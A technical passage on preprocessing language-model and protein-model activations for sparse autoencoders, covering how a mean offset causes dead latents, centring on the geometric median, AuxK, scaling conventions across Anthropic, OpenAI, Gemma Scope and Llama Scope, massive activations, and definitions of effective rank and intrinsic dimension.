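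The value of $\gamma$ also predicts how many latents are dead before training. Encoder directions start as random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, so their dot products with any fixed vector $v$ are approximately Gaussian, with mean zero and variance $\|v\|^2/d$. The shift therefore has a standard deviation of $\|\mu\|/\sqrt d$ across latents. The signal has a standard deviation of about $s=\|\sigma\|/\sqrt d$.

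A latent with a negative shift $-t$ fires on a token only if the signal there exceeds $t$. If the signal is Gaussian and the sample contains $N$ independent tokens, the expected number of such tokens is

$$N\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{t}{s}\right)\right],$$

where $\Phi(u)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $u$. Simon and colleagues count the latent as dead if this number is less than one, which happens when $t$ exceeds $C$ times $s$, with

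$$C=\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac1N\right).$$

(This $C$ is a number, unrelated to the covariance matrix.) For 100,000 tokens it is 4.26. It changes slowly with the sample, from 3.72 for 10,000 tokens to 4.75 for a million. The share of latents whose shift lies below $-Cs$ is

$$P(\text{dead by ReLU})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{-C\,\|\sigma\|/\sqrt d}{\|\mu\|/\sqrt d}\right)=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

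The dimension $d$ cancels, which makes $\gamma$ comparable between models of different widths. The formula depends on $\mu$ only through its length, so one coordinate with a mean of 1,000 and ten coordinates with means of 316 give the same prediction.

A TopK latent has to do more than exceed zero. It must rank among the $k$ largest of $m$ latents on at least one token. When $\gamma$ is large, shifts differ so much between latents that the signal can hardly change their order, and nearly the same $k$ latents have the largest inputs every time. The bar is then the shift that only a fraction $k/m$ of latents exceed. It equals $t_k\|\mu\|/\sqrt d$, with $t_k=\Phi^{-1}(1-k/m)$. Putting this bar in place of zero gives

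$$P(\text{dead by TopK})\approx\Phi\!\left(t_k-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

With 64 active latents out of 8,192, $t_k$ is 2.42. The formula counts every latent that never reaches the top 64, including those whose input is always negative.

| $\gamma$ | Offset's share of average squared length | Input never above zero | Never in the top 64 of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | about 0% | formula unreliable |
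| 5 | 96% | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 99.6% | 39% | 98% |

As $\gamma$ grows, the ReLU share approaches 50%, because a random direction is as likely to point against $\mu$ as along it. The TopK share approaches $1-k/m$, which is 99.2% here. The TopK formula is tight only when $\gamma$ is above about 3. Below that, the signal can still reorder the latents, and the assumption of a fixed threshold fails.

### Tests on artificial and real activations

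Simon and colleagues first tested the formulas on artificial data. They gave each sample 50 coordinates, built it from 5 of 100 random feature directions, and added a constant to one coordinate. Raising the constant raised the share of dead latents every time, and the ReLU formula matched the observed shares closely. In a second artificial dataset, they kept the offset fixed and changed the spread. The share of dead latents again followed $\gamma$, so it depends on the ratio between offset and spread rather than on either alone.

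The real activations came from 454 layers of 19 models. The rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the share of dead latents at initialisation was 0.82 for ReLU and 0.89 for TopK. Layers with a larger $\gamma$ therefore tended to have more dead latents, and the predicted shares were often close to the measured ones. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a $\gamma$ of about 15 and start with about 98% of their latents dead, the share in the table above. In some layers the ReLU formula predicts too many dead latents, because heavy tails in the signal occasionally lift a latent above zero.

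Subtracting the offset tests the cause of dead latents more directly. It cut the share of dead latents at initialisation from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3, with no other change to the SAE.

Only 87 of the 454 layers belong to language models trained on ordinary text. They come from GPT-2, two sizes of Pythia (a family of open models made for research), and two sizes of ModernBERT, which reads a whole passage at once instead of predicting the next token. All five models are small by current standards. The table compares them with the two protein models, using untrained TopK SAEs.

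| Model and layer | Dead latents, uncentred | Dead latents, centred |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layer 2 | 3.6% | 0% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 18 | 10.3% | 0% |
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 32.7% | 0% |
| ModernBERT-Large, layer 25 | 51.3% | 0% |
| ModernBERT, layer 5 | 67.5% | 0% |
| AlphaFold3 | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| ESM3, layer 1 | 98.9% | 20.8% |

For each model, Simon and colleagues list the layer with the most dead latents after centring. Every layer of the language models has none, so this rule does not single out a worst layer for them, and other layers may have higher uncentred shares. (The latents that stay dead in ESM3 do so because a few directions hold nearly all the variance.)

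Dead latents are a milder problem in language models, even where these starting figures look bad. Simon and colleagues could train an SAE with no dead latents on the middle layer of every language model they tried. On many of the protein and vision models, even the best configuration without centring left most latents dead.

### Why training removes the offset slowly

Training corrects the offset by adjusting the trainable parameter $b$, but this can take longer than anyone is willing to train. A dead latent adds nothing to the reconstruction, so its weights get no gradient from the main loss. It can become active again only if other parameters change. Simon and colleagues followed this process on artificial data with $\gamma$ set to 20.

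Latents that had positive inputs but had never reached the top $k$ began to do so within about 200,000 steps. The latents best aligned with $\mu$ first grew large enough to reconstruct the mean. Their values then fell, which lowered the value needed to reach the top $k$ and let other latents in. The timing was almost the same when $b$ was frozen at its starting value.

Latents whose input is always negative need $b$ to move towards $\mu$. With $b$ frozen, none of them revived. With $b$ free to move, their number was still falling after two million steps. The time $b$ needs grows quickly with $\gamma$:

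- At $\gamma\le5$, $b$ covered about 99% of the distance to $\mu$ within 200,000 steps.
- At $\gamma\approx20$, it covered about 90% in two million steps.
- At $\gamma\ge30$, it covered 50 to 70% in two million steps, and 75 to 90% of the latents were still dead.

One reason is that a weight multiplies the activation, while $b$ only adds to it. If an optimiser changes every parameter by 0.0001 at each step, moving one coordinate of $b$ from zero to 1,000 takes ten million steps. Raising a latent's weight on that coordinate by 0.1 takes 1,000 steps and adds 100 to the latent's input on every token. Simon and colleagues checked this with SignSGD, which changes all parameters by equal amounts. The latents learned to reconstruct the mean within a few thousand steps at every length of $\mu$ they tried. After a million steps, $b$ had covered about 60% of the distance with $\|\mu\|=10$ and had barely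 moved with $\|\mu\|\ge200$.

The latents learn to reconstruct the mean before $b$ does, which delays $b$ further. Once they reconstruct it, little error remains for $b$ to correct, and the gradient of $b$ no longer points consistently in one direction. With every other parameter frozen, $b$ reached 99% of $\mu$ in about 120,000 steps, whereas in normal training it had reached only 87% after a million.

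The share of latents that are dead at the start depends on $\gamma$, but the recovery time also depends on the absolute length of $\mu$. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 have the same $\gamma$, but $\|\mu\|$ is about 80,000 in AlphaFold3 and about 500 in the ESM3 layer. After the same amount of training, 98% of latents were still dead in AlphaFold3, while the share in the ESM3 layer had fallen to 83%.

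### What AuxK can repair

The usual remedy for dead latents is an extra loss term called AuxK, which Gao and colleagues introduced. It flags latents that have not fired for a long stretch of training, typically 10 million tokens. For each activation it takes the flagged latents with the largest inputs, typically 512 of them, and trains them to reconstruct what the main SAE missed. If $e=x-\hat x$ is the main error and $\hat e$ is the flagged latents' reconstruction of it, the full loss is

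$$\mathcal L+\alpha\,\|e-\hat e\|_2^2,$$

with $\alpha$ typically $1/32$. The term adds about 10% to the computing cost.

AuxK gives a gradient to latents that have positive inputs but never reach the top $k$, but it applies a ReLU first, so latents with negative inputs still get no gradient. Simon and colleagues found that $b$ approached $\mu$ no faster with AuxK than without it. AuxK therefore cannot revive the latents that started out pointing against the mean.

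When the bar falls, some of the latents above zero drop below it and die. These deaths cancelled about half of the revivals at $\gamma=20$ and nearly all of them at $\gamma=30$. AuxK prevented most of these deaths up to a $\gamma$ of about 20, but not at 30. On layer 24 of ESM3, where $\gamma$ is about 8, an SAE without AuxK ended training with about 75% of its latents dead. AuxK reduced this to about 25%, and centring alone kept it near zero from the start.

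### Measuring $\gamma$ and choosing the centre

A raw measurement of $\gamma$ can be far too low if token activations differ in length. Suppose the activations have a true $\gamma$ of 5, and one in 100 is then stretched to ten times its length. The mean grows by 9%, but the standard deviation grows almost fivefold, so $\gamma$ drops to about 1.2. Yet stretching a token's activation multiplies the inputs to all its latents by the same number, which leaves their order unchanged, so the same latents are dead as before.

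In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that the first token's activation is more than ten times longer than the others in most layers. Simon and colleagues therefore normalise each token's activation before measuring $\gamma$. This raised the measured value by a median factor of 2.5 across the layers of GPT-2 and 4.3 across those of ModernBERT-Large. In DINOv3-7B, a vision model with very uneven token lengths, $\gamma$ measured without normalisation was *negatively* correlated with the share of dead latents ($-0.61$).

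The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect activations from a sample of tokens, at the layer where the SAE will train.
2. Make a copy in which every token has the same length, and compute $\mu$, $\sigma$ and $\gamma$ from the copy.
3. Compute the geometric median of the activations in the form in which the SAE will receive them.
4. Set $b$ to this median before training starts.

The last step has the same effect as subtracting the median from every activation. It adds no computation at run time and does not change the loss function. Because $b$ remains trainable, the same solutions are still available, and centring changes only where training starts.

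Centring the activations requires subtracting each coordinate's average over tokens. Some SAE recipes subtract a different mean, which does not remove the mean offset. Gao and colleagues, for example, subtract from each activation the average of its own coordinates, which is one number per token. A coordinate that is 1,000 on every token remains far larger than the rest after this subtraction.

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the data, whereas the arithmetic mean has the smallest total *squared* distance. Squaring gives distant points much more influence. If 99 tokens are spread evenly around a centre at a distance of 1 in a high-dimensional space, and one more token lies at a distance of 1,000, the mean is 10 units from the centre, well outside the other 99. The median is only about 0.01 units from the centre, because every token pulls on it with equal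 force, however far away it is. The median stays within a bounded distance of the other tokens as long as fewer than half take arbitrary values.

Weiszfeld's algorithm finds the median by repeating a weighted average in which each token counts in inverse proportion to its distance from the current estimate:

$$m_{\text{new}}=\frac{\sum_j x_j/\|x_j-m\|}{\sum_j 1/\|x_j-m\|}.$$

Simon and colleagues compared the median and the mean of the activations on 500 tokens per model. The two nearly coincided in 15 of their 19 models, including GPT-2 and both Pythias. In both ModernBERT models and two vision models, a few tokens with very large activation norms made the norm of the mean 1.7 to 5.5 times that of the median. On layer 16 of ModernBERT, 55% of latents were dead at initialisation without centring, 89% with centring on the arithmetic mean, and 0% with centring on the median. On layer 20 of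 ModernBERT-Large, the figures were 35%, 88% and 0%. Simon and colleagues chose these layers because the two centres differed most there, so the results don't indicate how often the mean fails this badly.

When the mean offset is large, centring also improves the learned dictionary. On artificial data with $\gamma=40$, Simon and colleagues found that the average cosine similarity between each true feature direction and the most similar learned direction was 0.97 with centring and 0.38 without. On layer 24 of ESM3, a centred SAE with 2,048 latents had matching latents for 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentred one with 8,192 latents had them for 73. They report no comparable gain for language models, where centring barely changed the number of dead latents after training.

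### Which laboratories centre

Practice differs between laboratories and has changed over time. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on activations inside the feedforward block of a one-layer transformer. They subtracted a learned $b$ and started it at the geometric median of those activations. They had added $b$ after an SAE without it failed to find the right solution on toy data with an offset. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI also started $b$ at the geometric median. They found that its learning rate could vary over an extremely wide range with little effect on quality, probably because $b$ started close to its final value.

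The February 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* later reported a side effect of subtracting $b$. Some neurons in the one-layer model were only weakly active over the whole dataset, so the subtraction gave the encoder a constant non-zero input from each of them. Latents that almost never fired had put nearly all their encoder weight on these constants, with the opposite sign, which lowered their pre-activations on every token. The issue attributes the failure of these latents mainly to the L1 penalty, which stopped them from firing before they learned a useful direction. But the case shows that subtracting a poorly placed $b$ can create an offset in coordinates that had none.

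By April 2024, the training recipe in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) had stopped subtracting a centre from the encoder's input $x$. All biases started at zero, yet fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) also subtracted no centre in the encoders of Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of SAEs trained on the Gemma 2 language models.

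Leaving out the subtraction does not limit what a ReLU or JumpReLU encoder can compute, because

$$W(x-b)+c = Wx+(c-Wb),$$

and a trainable $c$ can absorb the extra term. It matters more for the TopK encoder described earlier, which has no $c$. In either case, starting all biases at zero leaves the shift in place when training begins.

Anthropic's result shows that an SAE on a language model doesn't always need centring. Centring also doesn't always prevent dead latents. The standard recipe of Gao and colleagues starts $b$ at the geometric median, but they still saw up to 90% dead latents when they took no other measures to prevent them. When they used AuxK and started the encoder directions parallel to the decoder directions, only 7% of the latents in their largest SAE were dead. Other causes of dead latents can matter more than the offset in a language model, especially when the dictionary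 is large. Simon and colleagues found that a strong L1 penalty could kill about 80% of the latents during training in a centred SAE on an image generator.

By January 2025, Anthropic had begun to correct the shift, though still without subtracting a centre. The recipe in its *Circuits Updates* (2025) uses a sample of the data to set each latent's entry in $c$ so that the latent initially fires on a fraction $10{,}000/m$ of inputs. A latent with a shift of $-10$ therefore starts with an offset that cancels it. The decoder's $b$ still starts at zero, so the active latents must at first supply the mean. The recipe also adds a small penalty on latents that do not fire. This penalty gives every inactive latent a gradient, so it can reach the latents with negative inputs that AuxK misses.

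## Choosing how to scale the activations

Centring moves the origin of the activations but does not make them similar in length. The norm of an activation (its length, $\|x\|$) can differ greatly between layers and between tokens, whereas the SAE loss assumes a comparable scale throughout. Researchers have four main ways to adjust the scale:

- Multiply every activation in the dataset by the same constant.
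- Divide each token's activation by its own norm, so that every token has norm 1.
- Apply LayerNorm to each token. This subtracts the average of the token's own coordinates and divides by their standard deviation, which gives every token a norm of $\sqrt d$.
- Z-score each coordinate, by subtracting its average over tokens and dividing by its standard deviation over tokens.

Dividing activations by a constant preserves their directions and relative lengths. Dividing each activation by its norm preserves only its direction, and LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of each token's coordinates. Z-scoring changes the angles between directions. If two coordinates have standard deviations of 10 and 1, the direction $(1,1)$ becomes $(0.1,1)$, and its angle to the first axis grows from 45° to 84°. Z-scoring partially whitens the activations, because it equalises the variances of the coordinates but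 leaves them correlated.

### How scale changes the sparsity penalty

Suppose that the decoder directions have unit length, and multiply every activation by a positive constant $r$. The same encoder and decoder directions still fit if $b$ and the encoder's offset also grow by a factor of $r$. The code becomes $rz$, the reconstruction becomes $r\hat x$, and the loss is

$$\|rx-r\hat x\|_2^2+\lambda\|rz\|_1=r^2\left(\|x-\hat x\|_2^2+\frac{\lambda}{r}\|z\|_1\right).$$

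The factor $r^2$ in front does not affect which dictionary has the lowest loss, so training on the longer activations with weight $\lambda$ is equivalent to training on the original ones with weight $\lambda/r$.

In Anthropic's April 2024 results, SAEs with 131,072 latents trained on the residual stream of a four-layer transformer had an average of 82 active latents at $\lambda=2$, 33 at $\lambda=5$ and 9 at $\lambda=10$. By the formula, halving the activations at $\lambda=5$ has the same effect as doubling $\lambda$ to 10, so it would reduce the average number of active latents from 33 to 9.

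A penalty on the number of active latents is even more sensitive to scale. When the activations and the code grow by a factor of $r$, the squared reconstruction error grows by $r^2$ but the count stays the same, so the effective weight is $\lambda/r^2$. JumpReLU thresholds also have to grow by a factor of $r$. Lieberum and colleagues found that raw activation norms in Gemma 2 can vary by several orders of magnitude between layers and between sites within a layer. If one layer's norms are ten times as large as another's, the same $\lambda$ is effectively 100 times weaker there.

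The constant $r$ does not affect TopK selection, because it leaves the order of the latents' inputs unchanged, but it can affect how quickly training converges. Simon and colleagues studied AlphaFold3 activations with 384 coordinates. Scaling these to an average norm of $\sqrt{384}$ would cut the distance that $b$ has to travel from about 80,000 to about 20. The ratio $\gamma$ between offset and spread would not change, and just as many latents would start out dead, but $b$ should reach the mean much sooner.

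### What the laboratories do

Later papers disagree about Anthropic's method. Simon and colleagues describe it as rescaling each token to a norm of $\sqrt d$, and Lieberum and colleagues as normalising the whole dataset. Anthropic's documents support the second description. Its April 2024 recipe scales the dataset "by a single constant" that makes the average norm $\sqrt d$, and Anthropic kept this rule in January 2025. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, also used one constant, but chose it to make the average *squared* norm equal to $d$.

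*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 256 SAEs trained on Llama-3.1-8B, has a similar ambiguity. The input is described as normalised to a norm of $\sqrt d$, which sounds like a rule for each token, but the formula divides $\sqrt d$ by the average norm, so every token gets the same factor. Of the five recipes in the table, only the one from Gao and colleagues at OpenAI scales each token separately. They subtract the average of the token's coordinates and then divide by the norm, which is LayerNorm up to a constant factor.

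| Recipe | Factor applied to $x$ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2024 and January 2025 | $\sqrt d\,/\,\mathbb E\|x\|$ | Average norm $\sqrt d$ |
| Templeton and colleagues | $\sqrt{d\,/\,\mathbb E\|x\|^2}$ | Average squared norm $d$ |
| Lieberum and colleagues (Gemma Scope) | $1\,/\sqrt{\mathbb E\|x\|^2}$ | Average squared norm 1 |
| He and colleagues (Llama Scope) | $\sqrt d\,/\,\mathbb E\|x\|$ | Average norm $\sqrt d$ |
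| Gao and colleagues | $1/\|x\|$, after subtracting the coordinate average | Every token has norm 1 |

A published penalty weight can be interpreted only alongside its scaling rule. Templeton and colleagues used an L1 weight of 5 and noted that this value depends on their normalisation. For activations with 4,096 coordinates, the equivalent weight at an average squared norm of 1 is $5/\sqrt{4096}$, or about 0.08. The example configuration in Decode Research's *Training SAEs*, the documentation of a widely used library, specifies both an L1 weight of 5 and a setting that scales the input by its average norm.

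A constant scale factor is easy to remove after training. Dividing the encoder's offset, any thresholds and $b$ by the constant gives an SAE that accepts raw activations, with the same encoder and decoder directions. Lieberum et al. and He et al. both released their SAEs in this form. Lieberum et al. also folded $b$ into the encoder's offset, so the released Gemma Scope encoders don't subtract it from their input. They did subtract it during training, with $b$ initialised to zero.

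### Massive activations

Scaling all activations by a single constant preserves the relative differences between tokens, some of which are extreme. In many language models, a few tokens, often the first in the text, have activations with far larger norms than the rest. Researchers call these massive activations.

Suppose that 99% of tokens have norm 1 and 1% have norm 10. The average squared norm is

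$$0.99\times1^2+0.01\times10^2=0.99+1.00=1.99,$$

so the long tokens supply half of it. If the SAE makes the same relative error on every token, they also supply half of the reconstruction loss. At a norm of 100 they would supply 99% of it.

The first token's share of the total squared norm also depends on context length. Gao and colleagues used contexts of 64 tokens. If the first token has norm 10 and the other 63 have norm 1, the first token supplies 100 of the total squared norm of 163, or 61%. In a context of 1,024 tokens with the same norms, it supplies 9%. Two researchers studying the same layer can therefore train on quite different losses just because they split the text into different lengths.

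An L1 penalty adds a second distortion. By the algebra above, a token ten times as long as the others has an effective $\lambda$ one tenth as large, so the SAE can use more latents on it. Massive activations also widen the gap between the two averages in the table. In the example with 1% long tokens, the average norm is 1.09, but the square root of the average squared norm is 1.41. Scaling by the average norm therefore leaves ordinary tokens 29% longer than scaling by the other average, with a correspondingly weaker penalty.

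The simplest remedy is to exclude the tokens most likely to be affected. Lieberum and colleagues left out padding and the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text, and He and colleagues also left out the start and end markers. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that Gemma Scope 2 follows the same practice. An SAE trained this way has not learned to reconstruct the excluded tokens, so anyone who substitutes its reconstructions into the language model should keep the original activations for those tokens.

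Excluding special tokens leaves in any massive activations on ordinary words. A threshold on the norm would remove them too, but then the results depend on the threshold. Qwen Scope, a collection of SAEs for the Qwen models, filters out activations with large norms, but *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* notes that Qwen Scope doesn't specify the exact threshold.

Clipping shortens any activation whose norm exceeds a chosen limit to that limit, which keeps the long tokens but limits their influence. With a limit of 2 in the example above, the long tokens' share of the total squared norm falls from 50% to 4%. Giving every token the same norm reduces that share to 1%, which is their share of the token count.

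The tokens included in an evaluation also affect how good an SAE appears. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tested released SAEs on Wikipedia text. A Gemma Scope SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B left 24% of the variance unexplained overall, but 30% on content tokens alone. The content-token figure was 1.25 times the overall figure for SAEs of different sizes and sparsity on that layer, and 1.06 times on layer 6. The constant ratio within a layer suggests that the overall figure is lower because the other tokens add variance to the denominator, not because of anything the individual SAEs learned.

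### What scaling each token discards

Dividing each activation by its norm removes the problem of massive activations, but it also hides the norm from the SAE. Whether this matters depends on whether the language model uses the norm. Most recent transformers apply RMSNorm to the copy of the residual stream that each attention or feedforward block reads:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)=\sqrt d\,\frac{x}{\|x\|}\odot g,$$

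where $g$ is a learned vector and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Making $x$ longer does not change the result, so the block receives only its direction.

The norm still matters to later layers, because each block adds its output to the original vector rather than the normalised copy. An update of length 1, perpendicular to the activation, turns a vector of norm 1 by 45° but a vector of norm 10 by about 6°. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) swapped either the directions or the norms of activations between random pairs of tokens. Swapping directions changed the model's predictions 219 times as much as swapping norms.

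Naihin and Stambler also changed the encoder. In an ordinary encoder, a latent's input before any offset is $\|x\|\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the centred activation and a unit-length encoder direction. They replaced this with $\|x\|^a\cos\theta$, up to a constant factor, and learned $a$ during training. An exponent of 1 gives the ordinary encoder, and an exponent of 0 removes the dependence on the norm. On layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, the learned exponent was 0.26 when all latents shared one. When each latent had its own, the average was 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5.

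These SAEs used BatchTopK, which keeps the $kN$ largest latent values across a batch of $N$ tokens instead of $k$ for each token. A token with a long activation vector has larger inputs to all its latents, so it can leave fewer active latents for other tokens. Naihin and Stambler found that most latents in the ordinary SAE had no counterpart in the modified one, and that 86% of these latents' activity fell on the quarter of tokens with the longest activation vectors. They then tested how well the single best latent could detect a labelled concept, such as the language of a text. Average accuracy over eight datasets was 67% for the ordinary SAE and 81% for the modified one, while both explained 77% of the variance.

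The size of this gain is uncertain. Naihin and Stambler also report that the ordinary SAE's reconstructions of the longest quarter of tokens were 9.5 times too long, with errors 185 times the variance within that group. Errors that large are hard to reconcile with an explained variance of 77% over all tokens, so the baseline may have been unusually poor. The gain was smaller elsewhere, at 3.4 percentage points on Gemma-2-2B and 5 to 7 points on Qwen3-8B. The Qwen3-8B result used ordinary TopK, which gives every token the same number of active latents regardless of its norm.

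In some cases, the norm seems to carry useful information. The ordinary SAE was 3.5 points better at detecting sentiment. It also did better in the deep layers of three older models that use LayerNorm instead of RMSNorm. Naihin and Stambler suggest that LayerNorm preserves some information about the norm. But LayerNorm also gives the same output when the whole activation is multiplied by a positive constant, so the deep-layer result still needs an explanation.

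To return to the original scale, one has to store each token's norm and multiply the reconstruction by it:

$$\hat x=\|x\|\;\hat u,\qquad \hat u=\text{the SAE's reconstruction of }\frac{x}{\|x\|}.$$

With LayerNorm, one stores each activation's coordinate average as well as its standard deviation. *ScopeSAE* (2026) does this for an SAE trained on activations from many layers at once, whose scales differ too much for a single constant. The stored numbers bypass the latents, so the SAE doesn't have to encode the length of each activation, which makes comparisons in the original units unfair. Gao and colleagues avoid this by measuring errors on the normalised activations.

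Dividing each token's activation by its norm also interferes with the assumption that features have independent coefficients. Suppose two perpendicular features each have a coefficient of 1 when present. A token with only one of them has norm 1, but a token with both has norm $\sqrt2$, so dividing by the norm lowers each coefficient to 0.71. The value of one latent then depends on which other features are present, unless one multiplies the code by the stored norm afterward. Dividing all tokens by the same constant avoids this problem. For an SAE with an L1 or JumpReLU penalty, excluding the massive activations and then applying a constant is therefore the more conservative choice, unless the remaining norms still vary widely. Even moderate variation in norm can produce heavy tails without any sparse features, as varying contrast does in photographs.

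### Scaling does not replace centring

Rescaling activations does not remove an offset shared by all tokens. Dividing by a constant shrinks the offset and the spread by the same factor. Dividing each activation by its own norm has nearly the same effect when the offset is large, because all tokens then have similar norms. LayerNorm also subtracts the average of each token's coordinates, but this is different from subtracting the mean activation across tokens.

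Simon and colleagues found that LayerNorm left about 20% of latents dead after training on layer 24 of ESM3, far fewer than with no preprocessing but more than with centring. Yet the SAE trained with LayerNorm matched fewer known biological concepts than the one trained with no preprocessing. On artificial data with a large offset, LayerNorm left most latents dead at most learning rates and made the learned directions less accurate. LayerNorm therefore affected training but did not substitute for centring. Simon and colleagues leave open how it affects models whose token norms vary widely.

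*D-Scope* (2026) found a similar pattern in an early layer of a diffusion transformer, a type of image generator. A TopK SAE used 1.5% of its dictionary on raw activations, 1.8% with LayerNorm and 7.4% with centring on the mean. With an L1 penalty, the figures were 3.4%, 2.9% and 9.9%.

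## Measuring how many directions carry the variance

Centring the activations and dividing them by a constant does not change the relative variances of different directions. These relative variances matter because an SAE reduces its squared error most by reconstructing the directions with the most variance. If a few directions held nearly all the variance, many latents would never fire.

The covariance spectrum lists the variances along the principal components in descending order. These variances are the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $A^\top A/n$, where the rows of $A$ are $n$ activations with their mean subtracted. A singular value decomposition of $A$ gives the same information, because its singular values $\sigma_i$ satisfy $\lambda_i=\sigma_i^2/n$. Each singular value is therefore proportional to the standard deviation along its component.

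The sample should contain many more tokens than the activations have dimensions, because too small a sample makes a flat spectrum look uneven. For Gaussian noise with a variance of exactly 1 in each of 4,096 directions, the measured spectrum runs from about 1.73 down to 0.47 with 40,960 samples, and from about 1.04 down to 0.96 with 10 million.

### Two definitions of effective rank

Effective rank reduces the spectrum to one number. Scale the spectrum into shares $p_i$ that sum to 1, and take the exponential of their entropy:

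$$r=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big).$$

If $k$ directions have equal variance and the others have none, $r$ is $k$. The two versions in use give very different results on the same data. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, define $p_i$ as each singular value's share of the total, $p_i=\sigma_i/\sum_j\sigma_j$. Simon and colleagues apply LayerNorm to each token and then use the eigenvalues, $p_i=\lambda_i/\sum_j\lambda_j$.

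Suppose four directions have variances of 100, 1, 1 and 1. Their singular values are in the ratio 10:1:1:1, so the shares are 0.77, 0.077, 0.077 and 0.077, and the effective rank is 2.2. The eigenvalue shares are 0.97, 0.0097, 0.0097 and 0.0097, which give an effective rank of 1.2. Squaring the singular values makes large shares larger, so the effective rank computed from eigenvalues can never exceed the one computed from singular values.

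The gap between the two effective ranks can be just as wide in a realistic number of dimensions. If the variance of the $i$th of 4,096 components is proportional to $i^{-0.7}$, the largest variance is about 340 times the smallest, and the first 500 or so components account for half the total variance. The effective rank is 90% of 4,096 when computed from singular values and 48% when computed from eigenvalues.

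Recent papers still compute effective rank differently. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) normalises singular values, whereas *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) normalises their squares. The second paper also applies the formula to a different object, the matrix that describes how a small change in an early activation alters the final one. Its effective rank of 6.7 for Llama-3.1-8B means that about seven directions of change survive passage through the whole model, not that the activations occupy seven directions.

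Preprocessing can matter even more than the definition. For activations with equal variance in 1,000 directions and an offset of $\gamma=5$, skipping centring lowers the eigenvalue version from 1,000 to about 1.5, because the offset counts as one very large direction. Tokens whose activations have large norms have a similar effect. If 1% of centred activations have ten times the norm of the rest and all point the same way, about half the variance lies along that direction, and the effective rank falls to about 63. Wang and colleagues therefore exclude activations whose norms lie more than five standard deviations from the mean, while Simon and colleagues use LayerNorm to equalise the norms.

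### Residual streams and attention outputs

SAEs can also train on the updates that each layer's attention block and feedforward block (MLP) add to the residual stream. Wang and colleagues compared both sites with the residual stream itself, using 10 million activations from each. They also checked five separate samples of this size from the attention output of layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, and the effective rank averaged 2,523 with a standard deviation of only 0.4.

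They also measured how many components the language model needs. They kept only the first $q$ principal components of an activation, passed the result to the remaining layers, and recorded the next-token prediction loss $L_q$. The fraction of loss recovered is

$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}}-L_q}{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{original}}},$$

where $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss after setting the whole activation to zero. The last two rows of the table are for the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The first row describes the general pattern across the models and datasets in their main comparison.

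| Measure | Residual stream | MLP output | Attention output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, as a share of the maximum | About 90% | About 90% | About 60% |
| Singular values above 1% of the largest | 100% | 100% | 74.7% |
| Components needed to recover 99% of the loss | 96.9% | 95.3% | 39.1% |

The loss measurement is stronger evidence than the effective rank because it shows that the model uses the weak directions of the residual stream. Almost every component is needed to recover 99% of the gap, even though this standard is lenient. Setting the residual stream to zero destroys everything the model has computed so far, so $L_{\text{zero}}$ is very high and the last 1% of the gap may still be a noticeable increase in loss.

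Attention outputs have a lower effective rank partly because of the matrix that writes them into the residual stream. Each head in an attention block writes to a subspace of limited dimension. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads of 128 dimensions each, so they could fill all 4,096 dimensions only if their subspaces did not overlap. Wang and colleagues suggest that the subspaces do overlap. They also separated the variance of the heads' combined output from the stretching done by the output matrix, and found that the matrix accounts for most of the decline in variance among the weakest components.

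The 90% figure for residual streams has exceptions. The middle layer of GPT-2 has an effective rank of 656 out of 768, or 85%. In Qwen3-8B, the effective rank is 77% on Chinese text and 49% on code, where it is lower than that of the attention output. In Qwen3-4B, it is 990 out of 2,560, or 39%, on ordinary English text. A researcher should therefore measure the spectrum on the same model, layer and kind of text that the SAE will use.

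Simon and colleagues report much lower effective ranks for residual streams, at 46% for GPT-2, 37% for Pythia-70M and 31% for Pythia-410M. Different definitions of effective rank can explain most of the gap. In the example with variances proportional to $i^{-0.7}$, computing the effective rank from eigenvalues instead of singular values lowers it from 90% to 48%. LayerNorm and the choice of layer could account for the rest. For instance, Simon and colleagues used layer 11 of GPT-2, while Wang and colleagues used the middle layer.

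Neither set of results shows a residual stream close to a small flat subspace. Even the lower figure for GPT-2 corresponds to about 350 directions. The variance is uneven, as it is in photographs, but the model still uses information in the weak components. Discarding them before training would remove part of what the SAE is supposed to explain.

### Estimates of intrinsic dimension

Activations could fill most linear directions and still lie on a curved surface of much lower dimension. Researchers try to measure this intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbouring activations. In $D$ dimensions, the number of points within a distance $r$ grows as $r^D$. If the density is locally uniform, the ratio $\mu$ of a point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour and its distance to its nearest satisfies

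$$P(\mu>t)=t^{-D},\qquad t\ge1,$$

so the average of $\ln\mu$ is $1/D$. The TwoNN estimator takes the reciprocal of this average over $n$ points:

$$\hat D=\frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^n\ln\mu_i}.$$

An average of 0.5 indicates two dimensions and an average of 0.05 indicates 20. Another common estimator, MLE, uses more neighbours. GRIDE compares the distances to farther neighbours, such as the 32nd and 64th, so that noise at short distances matters less.

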